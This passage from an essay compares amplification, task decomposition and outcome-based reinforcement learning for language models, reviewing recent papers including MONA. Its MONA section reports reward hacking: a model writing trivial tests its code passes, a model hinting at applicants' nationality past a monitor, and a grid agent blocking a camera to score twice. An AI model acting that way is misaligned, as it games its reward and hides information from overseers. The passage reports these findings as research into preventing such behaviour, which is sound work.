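| Report how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The placebo task also shows how hard it is to tell which way of splitting up the work is useful. To decide whether a trial had used a placebo, one part of the pipeline followed the developers' reasoning by listing the groups in the trial and checking whether any received a placebo. Another part asked the question of every paragraph and combined the answers. Accuracy rose from 71 to 98 per cent, almost entirely because of the second part. A plain keyword search reached 94 per cent on the same question, but only 10 per cent on describing the placebo.

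Reppert and colleagues reported that their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long documents. Newer models can read far more text at once, so this benefit may be smaller for them. The team also predicted that, without better tools for building pipelines, "outcome-based training will eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

### Models that learn how to split

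The second premise says that people have to design the structure. Several teams have since trained models to choose the split themselves.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*. They trained two versions of small Qwen models on competition mathematics, rewarding both based on their final answers. One version wrote an ordinary chain of thought, while the other learned to divide each problem first.

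1. The model writes four different lists of sub-problems for a problem, each with at least three entries.
2. For each list, it writes eight solutions that work through the sub-problems and then the original problem.
3. A solution earns a reward of one if its final answer is right. Nobody checks the answers to the sub-problems.
4. A list earns nothing if it is too short or badly formatted, or if all eight of its solutions fail while another list leads to a correct one.

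The table gives averages over four sets of competition problems. In the last row, both versions trained only on hard problems and could write longer answers.

| Model | Pass@1, chain of thought | Pass@1, splitting | Pass@32, chain of thought | Pass@32, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 8.2% | 10.4% | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 37.5% | 46.1% | 69.0% | 75.3% |
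| Qwen3, hard problems | 49.9% | 51.3% | 76.9% | 81.6% |

The gap of 8.6 points in the second row overstates the benefit of splitting. Before this training, the Qwen3 model scored 42.7 per cent with a chain of thought, so ordinary outcome training lowered its score. The splitting version improved on that starting score by only 3.4 points. In the last row, where the chain-of-thought version improved, splitting led by 1.4 points at the first attempt and by 4.7 points with 32 attempts.

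The three-entry minimum was essential. Without it, the model gradually stopped writing useful sub-problems and went back to solving each problem directly. The reward therefore favoured dropping the split, much as outcome training weakened subgoal setting in Countdown. Yet the model that had to keep splitting did better in the end, so a habit that disappears during training isn't necessarily worse than the one that replaces it. A rule set by people helped here, but it was very loose and left the content of every split to the model.

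Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, gave the model more freedom. (This is Apurva Gandhi, who did not work on the Countdown study.) Their model can start new copies of itself, give each one a sub-task, and combine the results in a short program, and those copies can do the same. It decides whether to delegate and what to ask for. Each copy's reward is

R = s + λ × (average s of the copies it started),

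where s measures success on its own task and λ sets the size of a bonus for useful delegation. With λ = 0.4, a copy that succeeds and whose helpers solve two of their three sub-tasks gets 1 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 1.27.

In a crafting game, where a program could check every sub-task, Gandhi and colleagues set λ to zero because the model could already solve some tasks by delegating before this training. They trained a 4-billion-weight model on recipes four to six levels deep, and it then solved recipes seven to nine levels deep. For questions about very long transcripts, they trained a 30-billion-weight model with the bonus and had another language model judge the sub-tasks. The trained systems could handle tasks too long for the model to read at once, learned more efficiently than a single agent, and finished up to 2.5 times as fast when the parts could run in parallel.

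A reward for solved sub-tasks can still encourage a bad split. In the school-bus problem, an agent that forgets to ask how many pupils take the bus will wrongly report ten buses. If its helpers correctly answer the questions it did ask, it still gets a reward of 0.4 when λ = 0.4. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) raises this objection and proposes giving a delegation no reward if the whole task fails, and credit for the share of the work it covers if the task succeeds. This reward helped when sub-tasks depended on each other but added little when they were nearly independent.

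The method in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to amplification, because it splits questions to improve the training signal for another model. One model learns to split questions, with rewards based on known answers. It then writes sub-questions for every training problem, and a second model learns from that guidance while it trains on final answers.

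These experiments weaken the second premise, because they show that models can learn to choose useful splits. But except for the judged sub-tasks in the transcript experiment, each method still relies on a known final answer or a checking program to determine whether a split was good.

### Amplification and outcome training, step by step

Amplification has more in common with outcome training than one would expect from the argument against amplification. Both methods use extra computation to get a better answer than the model would usually give, then train the model on the result.

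| Step | Iterated amplification | Outcome training, as in R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spend extra computation | Copies of the model answer sub-questions | The model writes 16 answers to the same question |
| Choose the split | A person, or a model that imitates the person | The model, in its chain of thought, if it splits at all |
| Certify the answer | The person's judgement in combining the parts | A program that knows the answer or runs tests |
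| Train the model | Learn to give the combined answer directly | Make high-scoring answers and their reasoning more likely |

Training by decomposition differs from outcome training more in how answers are checked than in how questions are split. Christiano and colleagues expected advanced models to take over the choice of sub-questions, and recent models have started to learn this. Suppose the person comparing transit designs always forgets maintenance costs. The model learns verdicts that ignore maintenance, the next round builds on those verdicts, and nothing in the training exposes the omission. In outcome training, a checking program gives a wrong answer a low score whatever caused the mistake, unless the check itself has a gap, which a model can then learn to exploit.

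The benchmark results are limited evidence about amplification, because amplification is meant for tasks without a known answer. When the answer is known, outcome training should have the advantage.

Amplification has a separate technical problem, because the original version compresses a tree of questions into one direct answer. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion to a fixed depth gives no more computational power than a single model that summarises its work as it goes, but recursion to unlimited depth gives exponentially more. A model that has to answer within one context may therefore be unable to reproduce what a very deep tree computes. A long chain of thought would give it more room, and amplification does not rule this out.

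The two methods can also be combined. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier learned from the combined verdict of its own repeated analyses. This resembles amplification with a simple, human-designed decomposition, although the verifier had first learned its standards from experts' marks.

### Training on an overseer's approval

Amplification relies on human judgement of a whole answer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead applied an overseer's judgement to each action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action also gets credit for rewards that arrive later, so a model can learn to set up a trick in one step and profit from it in another. Under MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), the model chooses each action to maximise only

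r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Later results have no effect on the reward for earlier actions. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on human preferences, or another AI system.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution, and was rewarded for how many of those tests the solution passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA became the better programmer despite earning less reward. It scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

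Another experiment asked the model to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and the hints got past a monitor. The MONA version did not learn to do this. But when the researchers based the approval on how a fixed copy of the model went on to decide, the hints came back. Approval therefore has to come from the overseer's expectations, not from results. That excludes step labels calculated from final answers, such as Math-Shepherd's.

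These experiments show that outcome training can do worse than the alternative when its measure of success is faulty, but Farquhar and colleagues deliberately built in that fault. The language-model tasks were also only two steps long, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to write bad code at first so that training had something to improve.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may reduce performance. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, that top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a MONA-trained program would have had trouble learning it. They still expect MONA to allow superhuman performance, because evaluating a plan is easier than coming up with it and carrying it out. For current systems, they recommend better monitoring instead of MONA, which they present as preparation for systems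 whose strategies people can't understand.

How much MONA reduces performance depends on the overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the original project's third task, a small grid game in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. In the original project's data, the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases under ordinary training. Under MONA with a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. The best version never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

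That low figure may be due more to short training than to the learned overseer, since Heath's run lasted 1,536 steps and the original about a million. An agent that rarely finishes the task also has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trained a model of R1's size on answers built by decomposition. The largest used GPT-3 in 2021, and the recent ones whose sizes are known used models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The inference from R1 to training by decomposition therefore rests on analogy, though the compounding errors and lost context that Wu and colleagues found support it.

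Developers could test the third claim more directly by training three copies of a base model on problems with known answers. The first would train on those answers. The second would train on answers that people reached by splitting the problems, with the known answers hidden until the final test. The third would train on answers that people gave without splitting, to show whether the decomposition helped. If the second copy fell far behind the first at equal computation, that would support the claim for checkable tasks.

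On the transit question, however, the first copy would have no known answers to learn from. Its developers would have to use a substitute, such as user satisfaction, a rubric or a model judge. Decomposition would then be competing with outcome training where outcome training is least reliable.
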